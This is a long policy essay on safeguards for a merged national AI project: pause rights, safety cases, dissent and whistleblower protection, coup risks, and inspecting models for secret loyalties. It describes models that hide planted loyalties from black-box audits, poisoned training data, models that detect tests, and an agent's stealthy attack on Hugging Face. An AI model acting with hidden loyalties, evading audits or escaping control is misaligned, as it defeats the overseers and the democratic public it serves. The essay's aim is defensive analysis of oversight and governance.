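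Managers could also declare the problem solved. Hastings-Woodhouse would like staff to settle safety issues below the board where they can, but warns against hasty fixes that can teach a model to hide bad behaviour. In the example, the team might train the model not to make outside connections, see no more of them and restart work by morning. But the model might have learned to avoid only the connections that the team can see. The project could let managers dismiss false alarms, such as those caused by a faulty sensor, and send the board any alarm that led to a change in the model.

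### Who should be able to stop the work

Some industries give everyone a similar power. At Toyota's factories, anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a fault, and it stays stopped while others deal with the problem. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines addressed junior staff's reluctance to speak up by adopting Crew Resource Management, which trains junior crew to be assertive with their captains. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence from simulators and real flights that communication failures, especially from junior to senior crew, often cause accidents.

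Toyota's experience is less useful to an AI project than that of airlines. A car factory has plenty of small faults, so workers get practice in stopping the line and soon find out whether they were right. A dangerous turn in a training run would be rare and ambiguous, and the engineer who raised the alarm might never learn whether it was justified. This is closer to the position of a co-pilot, who may have to contradict an impressive superior on incomplete evidence. Airlines had to train people to use their authority to speak up, because many would otherwise have been too polite, and an AI project would probably have to do the same.

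The main objections are false alarms and sabotage. In a project with 1,000 staff, if one in ten of them wrongly stops the main run for an hour each year, the project loses 100 of the year's 8,760 hours, or a little over 1%. If all of them do it, it loses about 11%. A 1% loss is reasonable for a chance to stop a catastrophe, but an 11% loss would lead managers to punish people for raising alarms, which would be worse than the delay.

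A saboteur could do more harm, for example by repeatedly stopping a run while a rival catches up. But each halt would leave a record of who ordered it and the reason they gave, and a spy with that access could probably do more damage by quietly stealing the weights. The approval rule also limits this risk. Keeping the run off until somebody approved a restart would weaken that protection, but the project could compensate by having a senior person on call at all hours who must decide within an hour whether to restart.

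Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a milder rule, under which staff could only request a pause and the auditors or risk monitors would have to answer quickly. Which rule is better depends on how fast a model could become uncontrollable. If it would take days, a request is enough. Some people think an AI that improves itself could become vastly more capable within hours or minutes, which she calls speculative but not thoroughly refuted. Because a needless halt does so little harm, even a small chance of losing control that quickly favours letting staff stop the run without waiting for an answer.

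American workers already have a weaker version of this right. In Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall (1980), the Supreme Court held that employers may not punish workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. This would let an engineer refuse to work on a dangerous run, but not stop the run.

### Safety cases and checkpoints

An emergency pause deals with dangers that somebody has noticed. To address dangers that nobody has noticed, Hastings-Woodhouse would make the project stop at fixed points and show that it is safe to continue, using a safety case for a specific claim such as "this model cannot copy itself out of the data centre". Aerospace, nuclear and car companies have long used safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026), they are also becoming prominent in the safety policies of leading AI developers.

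A single model would face at least four checkpoints, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve the case at each.

| Checkpoint | What the project wants to do next | What makes the case difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Start the main training run | The model does not exist yet, so the case rests on forecasts from smaller ones |
| After pre-training | Refine the model and add safety training | Further training may bring out abilities that the first tests missed |
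| Before internal use | Let staff use the model, for research or other work | The model may have behaved well only because it detected the tests |
| Each new permission | Connect the model to the internet, or give it more data, computing power or authority | An old case may not cover the new access |

The board would also decide how much risk is acceptable, and could set different limits for different dangers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. It also requires emergency plans before a commercial plant can operate. Hastings-Woodhouse wants safety cases to include similar plans for a model that turns dangerous after staff have started using it.

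Reactor designers calculate the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts they understand. Nobody can do that for a neural network, so developers have to rely heavily on tests. To be 95% confident that a model does something disastrous less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 uses in a row without a disaster. Even that would prove little if the model could detect that it was being tested.

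### Whether anyone can write one for a very capable system

In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse concluded that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of the time. She suggested that a thorough understanding of what happens inside a model, or a mathematical proof that it is safe, might make one possible, but thought it unclear how long the necessary breakthroughs would take.

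*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that the traditional method of building safety cases needs a system with clear boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing, and that modern AI has none of these. It offers a reusable template that would make AI safety cases easier to write and check, but would not supply missing evidence. Feakins also wants to rethink safety cases for alignment, and works through an example that covers deceptive models and models that help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

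The inability case, in which a developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, is the easiest kind to make but is becoming less useful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) predicts that such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models, citing the stealth and awareness of its situation that an OpenAI agent showed in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The developer then needs a control case, which argues that monitoring and other restrictions would stop a model that did try.

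A control case applies only where its controls are in place. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a trial in which a company it calls RobotCorp tried to build on a Google DeepMind safety case. DeepMind had presented it as an inability case, but it relied on DeepMind's own oversight of the model, which customers don't get with the model. In a merged project, the customers would be other parts of the government. If the board approved a model for use inside the project's closely watched data centre, an intelligence agency that later received the model would need its own safety case.

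Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to insist on safety cases even though it may be unable to write them, and she accepts that this makes long pauses likely. Her rule is consistent, but a government in a hurry would resent pauses of unknown length, and the board would probably start accepting weaker cases. The board could slow that decline by approving narrow uses under heavy monitoring, and by disclosing, at least to Congress, which parts of each case rest on evidence and which on judgement.

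### Dissent that requires an answer

Many concerns fall short of an emergency, such as an engineer's belief that a test is badly designed or that the team has misread the results. Several US agencies have dissent channels for such concerns. Some channels, like the State Department's, mainly make sure that leaders hear the disagreement, while others require the agency to resolve it. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the second kind for AI because these disputes would mostly be technical. Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions.

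Under the NRC's 2023 directive on the process, an employee submits a written objection to an established agency position. A panel, normally of three people, reviews it, and the dissenter can supply a list from which one member is chosen. No member may have authority over the dissenter, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and must explain the decision. The dissenter can then appeal. Someone who wants to stay unnamed can ask a manager to act as a surrogate, but the surrogate knows who they are, and the agency warns that it cannot always protect a dissenter's identity. A related process lets staff object to a draft before the agency has settled its position.

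An AI project could use both. Objections to a draft safety case could go to the board along with the case, and objections to an approved model could go to a panel, perhaps of auditors. But two of the NRC's rules would not suit it well. Contractors can file an objection but cannot appeal, and in a merged project many of the best engineers might be contractors. Dissenters must also carry out the decision they opposed. That is reasonable in a dispute over paperwork, but an engineer who believes a training run could be catastrophic should be able to refuse to work on it.

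The process has also been slow. In December 2016 a backup generator exploded during a test run at the Palo Verde nuclear plant. The plant's licence let the reactor run for ten days without it, and the NRC agreed to extend this to 21 days and then 62. Some NRC staff formally objected, as Lochbaum (2017) recounts in *NRC's Decision Making*. The directive sets a goal of resolving an objection within 135 business days, or about six months, so a 62-day permission could expire long before the objection is resolved.

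In March 2026 the NRC cut this goal to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish, and a screening tool ranks each objection by its importance to safety. Staff use the two processes about ten times a year or less, which is few enough for the agency to take them seriously. Faster reviews would suit an AI project much better, but the screening might not. AI experts often disagree about how serious a danger is, so whoever did the screening could settle a dispute before the panel met.

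In a letter dated 18 September 2026, two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC for every staff objection to its current rewrite of the nuclear safety rules, along with management's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The law founding an AI project could require the project to send every dissent, and the reply to it, to a cleared committee of Congress.

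### Whistleblower law

A dissent channel doesn't help if the people who run it are part of the problem, or if using it gets someone fired. The law that protects federal whistleblowers may not cover people who use dissent channels. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints, has called the question "untested", according to Hastings-Woodhouse. Contractors rely on a 2013 defence law, permanent since 2016, which covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who thinks there is a 2% chance that a model will sabotage its successor would struggle to call the danger specific. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal that would cover this engineer by protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

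Secrecy further weakens the position of staff who raise an alarm. The 2013 law does not apply to intelligence agencies, so it might not cover the project's contractors if such an agency ran the project. Staff could not legally give classified evidence to a newspaper, so they could take it only to inspectors general and cleared members of Congress. Managers can also end someone's career by withdrawing their security clearance, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988, courts have been very reluctant to second-guess such decisions.

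Raising an alarm can also be difficult at private AI companies. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report law-breaking, but that the dangers that worried OpenAI's staff were not illegal.

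Legislators have been slow to fill this gap. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would ban retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Anyone who faced retaliation could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. Twenty-two groups signed a letter supporting the bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* reported in June 2026 that the bill had not moved since going to committee on the day it was introduced. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described federal protection as a proposal. California's AI safety law does protect whistleblowers, but Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) found that late amendments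 narrowed who qualifies.

The founding law of a merged project could also solve part of this problem by making the pause thresholds and checkpoints legally binding. Training past a threshold or skipping a checkpoint would then be illegal. An engineer who reported it would have to prove only that the project had gone ahead without permission, not how dangerous the model was.

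## Preventing a merged project from being used to seize power

Rules for reporting and pausing deal mostly with models that do something their operators did not intend. A model that obeys perfectly can also be dangerous if the person giving it orders wants to stay in office after losing an election, or to run the country without standing for election.

AI companies currently have the best models but no soldiers or police. The government has to buy its models from them, and they can refuse, as Anthropic did over its two red lines. A merged national project would put the models and the armed forces under one chain of command, and no rival developer would have models good enough to obstruct it.

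### How AI could make a coup easier

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to take control of a government. They say three things would make such a coup easier: AI that replaces the people whose cooperation a leader would otherwise need, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

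Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many people to help, or at least to stay out of the way. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall or leak, and workers can strike. Aschenbrenner cited generals' refusal of illegal orders as one reason to trust the American military, but generals matter less if the orders go straight to machines. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how a government might openly train its military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law. Whoever held the office could then order a coup. The force might not need to be large, since plotters mainly need to stop everyone else from organising against them. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

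Civilians would lose influence too. A strike achieves little if AI does most of the work, and a government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less financial reason to keep voters healthy and content.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines a model as having a secret loyalty if somebody has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal, and has hidden this from its operators, auditors and users. The principal could be a foreign state, a company executive or a president. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) points out that a secret loyalty is designed to escape the notice of customers, regulators and the press, who can at least object to a loyalty that a developer writes into its published rules. In the nearest thing to a real case, a mild one, xAI's Grok 4 turned out in July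 2025 to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, which may well be true.

Secret loyalties become much more dangerous once AI does most AI research. The most worrying case in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is a model that pursues a hidden goal constantly, without waiting for a password. Such a model could tamper with the development of its successors so that they share its loyalty. A single insider would then need to act only once, and could have left the project long before a secretly loyal model reached the army.

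Exclusive access matters because the best systems may be able to plan a takeover, break into military computers or write a tailored appeal to every member of Congress. A merged project could keep those systems for itself because it would have no rivals to lose customers to. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties easier to hide, because outsiders with weaker AI might be unable to find them.

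Nobody can say how likely such a seizure of power is. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, AI may turn out less capable than these writers expect, and people who hold power now will fight to keep it. A plotter might also hesitate to rely on an AI that could turn against them. 80,000 Hours grants all this and still ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, partly because a regime defended by AI could be very hard to remove. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes even after the dictator died. The argument depends more on how bad and lasting the outcome would be than on its being likely.

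### Project Fortress

80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a fictional scenario. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI builds an AI that can do AI research as well as people. Its competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The US government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it creates Project Fortress, which puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and lab executives. Apex uses its lead to get three of the council's nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

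By 2032 AI companies account for most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. People with no connection to the council or the big companies can use only limited consumer models. When Apex wants to merge with Paradox AI, the president proposes blocking the merger because the two companies would together control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. All the council's AI systems run on Apex technology and subtly favour Apex. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and put China ahead, and the proposal is dropped.

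By 2035 the executives' AI drafts most of the council's proposals, evaluates the options and controls what the other members see. As a result, the executives don't need to seize the council openly, although they could.

Apex never holds a majority of the seats, and nobody sends in troops. There were at least four points at which somebody could have stopped it:

1. In 2029 the government could have bought the council's security systems and AI advisers from several companies, or from companies without seats.
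2. Over the next three years it could have given Congress and the courts advanced models of their own.
3. Before the council came to rely on Apex's systems, outside inspectors could have tested them for loyalty to Apex.
4. In 2032 the president could have asked for a second forecast from a model that neither Apex nor Paradox had built.

The last option was probably available only if somebody had already taken one of the earlier ones, because otherwise there might have been no independent model good enough to consult by 2032. The easiest time to act was 2029, when Apex was a few months ahead and the government could still have turned to its competitors.

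In this story, company executives capture a government project. With small changes, a president could capture it instead, by appointing loyal officials to the council and having its AI favour the ruling party. 80,000 Hours warns that a remedy for one of these dangers can make the other worse. Stronger government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

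### Shared access

The obvious remedy for exclusive access is to give other people systems that are nearly as good. 80,000 Hours proposes sharing the best capabilities widely where that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. In the 2032 scenario, congressional staff or a judge hearing a challenge to the Apex merger could have used their own model to check the forecast of economic collapse.

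Forethought suggests two rules for a developer that gets far ahead. The developer would have to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. Those buyers would be about a year behind if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and only a month behind if AI researchers speed this up to tenfold a month, but the gap in ability could be just as large. The second rule limits the leader's advantage in effective compute, but nobody knows how large an advantage is enough to overpower everyone else.

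A project that provides access over a network can cut off that access or quietly substitute a worse model. Taking back weights that Congress already runs on its own computers would be much harder, although those models would go out of date. More copies would also give spies more opportunities to steal the weights, and some capabilities, such as designing biological weapons, are too dangerous to share with many people.

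Shared access also fails if the shared models are disloyal. In the Fortress story, most of the AI advisers that people consult about the merger are Apex and Paradox models, and they argue persuasively for it. Congress would need models from more than one developer, which a fully merged project could not offer.

### Logs and second signatures

A project could require at least two people to approve any change to a model's training and any use of its most capable models for sensitive work. It could also record every instruction in a log that those people cannot alter. These measures are meant to stop a single insider from making a model secretly loyal to them or using a huge AI workforce for private ends.

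The rule has to cover the most senior staff. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Dave Banerjee says he is most worried about foreign states and the leaders of AI companies. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the training systems, use versions of a model without the usual refusals, and get around monitoring. They will also be among the last people AI replaces. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* likewise recommends access controls that trust nobody by default, including executives.

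Banerjee thinks logs of what people tell the AI would be especially useful. He expects that planting a sophisticated loyalty will be too hard for one human researcher, so the attacker will have to ask an AI to do it. The request has to be in nearly ordinary language and specific enough to act on, so overseers could look for it in the logs. That is easier than following the work of an AI far more capable than they are. This seems right for a lone insider, though a clever one might divide the job into harmless-looking requests.

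Requiring a second signature does least to constrain whoever appoints the signatories. American forces need two people to carry out a nuclear launch, but the president alone can order one. A president could similarly appoint two compliant officials to an AI project and fire them if they refused. Sending the log to Congress automatically would be harder to undo in secret. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals also leaves more room for informing Congress this way than for giving it a veto.

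### Inspecting models for secret loyalties

In 2026 researchers began to measure how well inspectors can find a planted loyalty, and the early results are discouraging. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) prepared versions of an open model in three sizes. These behaved like normal assistants except in narrow circumstances, where they encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action in favour of one politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations meant to set it off, but in at most 1% when the circumstances were the same and the politician was different.

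They then tested the models without looking at their internal workings, making 30 attempts with each of five simple techniques, such as asking a model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of a confession for it to finish. Testers who did not know which politician the model favoured found nothing, even when they knew what circumstances triggered its loyalty. Once they knew the politician's name, the best technique worked in five of 30 attempts (17%). An automated auditing tool could not reliably tell these models from unmodified ones until it had both the name and the circumstances. Even then, some unmodified models gave answers that looked loyal to the politician.

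Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave a small commercial model 100 random conversations from each set of training data and asked it to rate how worrying they were.

| Share of planted examples in the data | Conversations given the top rating | How many of those were planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

In each sample, the checker gave the top rating to two harmless conversations, or about 2% of them. Two false alarms are manageable in a sample of 100, but a real attacker might plant only one example in 100,000, which a sample that small would almost certainly miss. The checker would have to read every conversation, and in a million conversations it might raise 20,000 false alarms for ten real examples. A merged project would have the resources to investigate them with more AI, if it chose to. Attackers may also learn to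 use training data that looks innocent, which would defeat this kind of check.

The models were fairly small, and the experiment did not test methods that examine a model from the inside. Such methods have caught simpler hidden triggers in earlier research, so inspectors with access to the weights may do much better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that loyalties are undetectable, but an agency that can only send questions to a finished model should not certify that the model has none.

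Banerjee is more hopeful. He argues that a planted loyalty is easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning goals that a model picks up in training without anyone intending it. Three of his reasons look quite different inside a merged project:

- Few people are plausible principals. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, such as senior officials and chief executives, and 500 to 2,000 if he includes every insider with access to training. A merger does not change this much.
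- Different companies' models are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so they can check each other's work. A merged project may have only one family of models.
- Whoever catches a loyalty can trace it to the attacker and prevent another attempt. This is much harder if the attacker is the president, who oversees federal prosecutors and can pardon federal crimes.

The short list of principals is the most useful of these, but inspectors still have to work out which circumstances to test. Suppose they test 25 principals in 100 circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination. That takes 50,000 conversations, or 4 million if the list has 2,000 names. Lamerton and Roger think an exhaustive search would be too expensive even for a moderately broad list, but a national project could probably pay for it. It would be harder to make sure that one of the 100 circumstances is close to the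 one the attacker chose.

Inspectors also need tools that the project did not make. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that somebody with access to the training systems could compromise the monitoring model too, and recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems being evaluated. After a merger, there may be no other source of comparable quality. The founding law could require that the separate companies' last pre-merger models be preserved and given to the inspectors. Those models would fall behind, but inspectors could still use them to check the project's first few generations of models, and a secret loyalty caught in those generations could not pass to later ones.

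The simplest way to defeat an inspection is to refuse access, as the Energy Department did with its own safety board, so the founding law would have to require the inspectors' approval too.

Detection research carries some risk, because inspectors need disloyal models to practise on. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes a 2026 exercise, run by Apart Research and Formation Research, in which participants received small models with a hidden loyalty and had to work out whom the models served. One of the researchers behind the agenda suggests publishing what people learn from such models but not how to make them. That seems a sensible compromise, although it makes the results harder to reproduce.

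### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI takes over work that soldiers and officials now do, developers could train it to refuse orders that a conscientious soldier or official would refuse. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues develop this idea in *Law-Following AI*, which 80,000 Hours calls the main paper on the topic. An AI that obeys the law would still work for its superiors, but it would not help them arrest opponents without legal grounds or cancel an election.

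Training models to refuse illegal orders is the most direct way to replace the check that is lost when seizing power no longer requires human cooperation, and it could be more reliable than that check in one respect. Soldiers often go along with an illegal order out of fear or because everyone around them is obeying, while copies of a well-trained model would all refuse for the same reason. That uniformity is also a weakness, because anyone who finds an argument that persuades one copy to comply can use it on all of them.

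The government's lawyers would normally be the first to say what is lawful, as they were in Anthropic's dispute. If the AI accepted their opinion, it would stop very little, but many people with no interest in a coup would worry about an AI that relied on its own reading of the constitution. A reasonable middle course is to train it to refuse a short list of plainly unlawful acts and to follow court rulings on the rest. This doesn't settle what it should do when two people claim to be the rightful president and the courts have not yet ruled, but it should probably help neither. Its refusals should never extend to resisting shutdown, because that would create a new way to lose control of AI.

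As with any trained limit, a leader could have engineers remove a model's lawful behaviour, or could use a version that was never trained to have it. Developers keep such versions for testing, which is another reason to require a second signature to use them. A secret loyalty in the model could also override its lawful behaviour at a critical moment.

AI that obeys the law would do little to prevent a slow takeover like the one in Fortress, though it is a better defence against a sudden coup. Getting three seats on a council is legal, and so is selling the council software. The slanted economic forecast might be fraud, but only if someone could show that the slant was deliberate.

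### Limits on earning, lobbying and advertising

Forethought also suggests limiting the project's activities outside its own field. The law could restrict its right to make money, since a project that cannot earn depends on Congress for its budget. It could also forbid the project to pay for advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby politicians, which would leave it fewer ways to turn its technical lead into political support.

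Inspectors can enforce these limits more easily than most others because payments leave records and advertisements are public. But limits on the project do not bind the companies around it. In the Fortress story, Apex and Paradox still exist as firms and could lobby on the council's behalf, so the founding law would have to cover contractors and executives who sit on the project's board. The law would do little to limit a president, who can speak to the whole country without buying an advertisement. A project might also persuade people through its models' answers, which spending rules would not cover.

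These limits would have changed Fortress most if they had also barred the council from deciding military purchases and income redistribution. By 2032 it was deciding both, and its control over who got paid gave it influence with little need for lobbyists.

### Centralizing only pre-training

In the most ambitious design, which Forethought suggests, the merged project could only pre-train models and test their safety. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of AI development, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would refine them, connect them to tools and sell them as products.

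In a fuller version of the idea, more than five companies would adapt the project's models. The project could not sell anything, so it could not charge monopoly prices or spend profits on lobbying. Only the project could increase the effective compute used in pre-training, so American developers would not race each other at that stage. The public would still benefit from competition, because a company that offered poor or biased products would lose customers to the others.

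This attractive compromise has a loophole. The project cannot test whether a model is dangerous without refining it enough to see what it can do, so it would have to build its own capable agents, including ones that do AI research, and would have them before any company did. Officials could then misuse the project just by using those agents for something other than testing. The effectiveness of the ban on other activities therefore depends on the logs and inspections that enforce it.

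A loyalty planted during pre-training could also reach every company's products. Refining a model might remove it, but research has found that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. The companies' models would look independent but come from the same pre-trained model, so using them to check each other would be less reliable than using models from separate developers.

The design also assumes that pre-training stays the decisive stage. If more progress comes from later training, or from giving a finished model more computing power to think with, the companies would control much of frontier development. Power would be less concentrated, but the companies could race each other again in those stages.

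### Whether a powerful project would obey its own rules

All these remedies face the same objection, which is that a project might ignore its checks once it has enormous power. Forethought asks what would "concretely" stop it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the extreme case, in which AI improves itself so fast that the first project to build AGI determines what happens next in the world. The project would hand power back only if it chose to, for instance by giving the weights to political leaders.

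One reply is that the checks mainly have to work before the project gains a decisive lead. A project that is six months ahead still needs chips, electricity, money from Congress and the work of people who could resign, so others can still penalize it for breaking a rule. The strength of this reply depends on how quickly the project gains a decisive lead. If that takes years, Congress could discover a violation, hold hearings and cut off the money. If it takes only a few weeks, Congress might learn of the violation too late to respond effectively.

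Another reply is that most of a project's board members, generals and senior engineers would lose if one of their colleagues took over. 80,000 Hours points out that almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today. The people inside the project could stop a takeover if they acted together, but each of them needs to know that the others have noticed it. Clear rules help with this even when nobody can enforce them. If the law requires that Congress receive the log every day, everyone learns at the same time that something is wrong when a log doesn't arrive. A slow takeover like the one in Fortress gives no such signal unless it has to break a written rule.

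The replies are most convincing for checks that outsiders physically hold. A project can ignore a duty to grant access, but it cannot easily erase a model that Congress runs in its own data centre or a court's copy of its logs. If takeoff is fast, these may be the only checks that survive, and they have to be in place before it starts.

Keeping the companies separate avoids some of this risk, which is the main reason Davidson and Hadshar lean against merging. But Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others as AI speeds up AI development. No rival would then be able to check that company's models, and it would be subject to fewer rules than a merged project unless the law already required inspections, logs and shared access of private developers.

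## Keeping safety researchers and their work inside the project

Inspections, logs and pause rules depend on people who can tell when a model is misbehaving. Most of those people work on safety teams at a few companies. A merger would give them new managers and move their work into a secured project that some of them could not join.

### What a safety team needs

Researchers need a security clearance to work inside a classified project, and only US citizens can hold an American one. In rare cases an agency can give a foreign national limited access to secret material, but not to top secret material. Many researchers at the leading labs are foreign nationals, so the classification level officials choose for the models will largely determine who can be on the safety team.

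The Manhattan Project was more flexible. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked at Los Alamos after officials waived a rule that would have required him to take British or American citizenship. But officials made those exceptions for people they needed to build the bomb. Officials running an AI project may be less willing to make them for safety researchers whose job is to find reasons for delay.

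Some safety work can be done outside the project's secure facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would put research on verifying international agreements in a national laboratory with lighter clearance rules, because this research reveals little about the models. The same could apply to studies of older or openly available models. Foreign researchers would then keep their jobs, but they would be working on models much less capable than the ones that worry them.

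The safety team needs access to the models, including unreleased versions and versions without safety training, and to the records of how engineers trained them. It also needs computing power that managers cannot take away in a busy month. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new safety team, Superalignment, 20% over four years of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

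Even if the company kept a promise in that form, the share of computing power it guaranteed would shrink. If a project's computing power doubles every year, an allocation that starts at 20% of the total falls to 2.5% after three years. The founding law should instead guarantee a percentage of whatever computing power the project has at any given time, and let an auditor see the usage records.

A safety team that reports to whoever runs the training is in the same weak position as the in-house auditors. But if the team is fully separate, engineers may not tell it about a training run until the run is nearly over. One compromise is to seat safety researchers among the engineers but have their pay and promotion decided by someone outside the capability teams who can go directly to the board.

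Researchers also need some right to publish, because outside scientists find mistakes that colleagues miss. And a researcher who can never publish will struggle to find another job, which makes it riskier to displease their current employer.

### What staff can settle before a merger

Researchers have the most bargaining power while they can still refuse to join the project. A company could write transfer terms into its employment contracts and any merger agreement. For example, the terms could require that the safety team move as a unit with its share of computing power, and that anyone who later left over safety be free to say so publicly. Like red lines, these promises would be unenforceable after the merger unless Congress copied them into the project's founding law, but they would at least give staff a document to cite.

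One precedent is a promise that the physicist James Franck obtained when he joined the Manhattan Project in 1942. It allowed him to present his views on using the bomb to someone at the highest level if the United States was about to get it first. He invoked the promise in 1945, with mixed results.

Published safety methods would be more likely than promises to survive a government takeover. Once a lab has released a technique for monitoring models, researchers anywhere can use it. But officials could still classify later work. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, inside or outside the government. If the law establishing the project applied the same rule to AI, it could bar university researchers from sharing their own work, even if they had never seen a classified model. They therefore have good reason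 to ask for an exemption early.

Outside reviewers need to start seeking clearances even sooner, because an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor each application and the checks often take months. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for independent experts at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and at the research groups Redwood Research and FAR AI. If their staff obtained clearances now, perhaps by helping the Commerce Department's testing centre with classified tests, they could inspect a merged project in its first weeks.

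### Several research agendas at once

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each safety research agenda that the project pursues, because nobody knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly to compare results, and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. She gives two examples of agendas, without endorsing either: Superalignment, which aimed to use AI systems to help align more capable ones, and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge its own answers against written principles.

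Separate companies already pursue different research agendas without anybody planning it, because their research leaders disagree. A merged project would have a single leadership team, which might reasonably think it wasteful to fund five approaches when one has the best results so far. But the best early results may come from whichever approach is easiest to measure.

If a project splits the work of 60 cleared safety researchers among six teams of ten, each team may be too small to run a serious experiment on a frontier model. If managers can merge teams, a team that fears losing its independence will also be less candid about its failures. Requiring the board's consent before managers close a team would reduce that fear a little.

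### AI systems that do the research

AI systems may eventually do most of the project's research on both safety and capabilities. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the safety teams to write a plan for this, which the board would have to approve. The plan would list the agendas and experiments that automated researchers should work on, draw red lines around the authority people may give them, and set a hard limit on how much they may speed up development.

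A limit would help human supervision keep pace with development. If AI makes development 30 times faster, people may need to spend at least 30 times as many hours over the same period to review it as carefully as before. A project with 20 reviewers would then need 600, all with security clearances. The project could use AI to review AI, but someone would still have to check the reviewing systems.

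A measurement at Anthropic shows how hard such a limit would be to apply. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version of the report was a speedup of just under two times, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

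METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a merged project set its limit at a twofold speed-up, its managers could report 1.97 and carry on. The limit would be harder to evade if outsiders measured the speed-up and if extra review began well below the limit.

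Hastings-Woodhouse does not list the red lines. Obvious candidates are bans on an AI system approving changes to its own training, widening its own permissions or altering the tools that monitor it.

How much automated research goes to safety depends largely on computing power, because AI researchers run on the same chips as everything else. A safety team with a tenth of the chips would have roughly a tenth of the AI workforce. Managers would be tempted to reassign that workforce to work on making AI smarter. Dario Amodei has written that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Safety research is also harder to automate. A benchmark can show that a new training method works, but a person has to judge an argument that a model is honest, and few people can do that.

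### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The arrangements that followed are the closest thing to a trial of letting outsiders scrutinize a frontier project from within.

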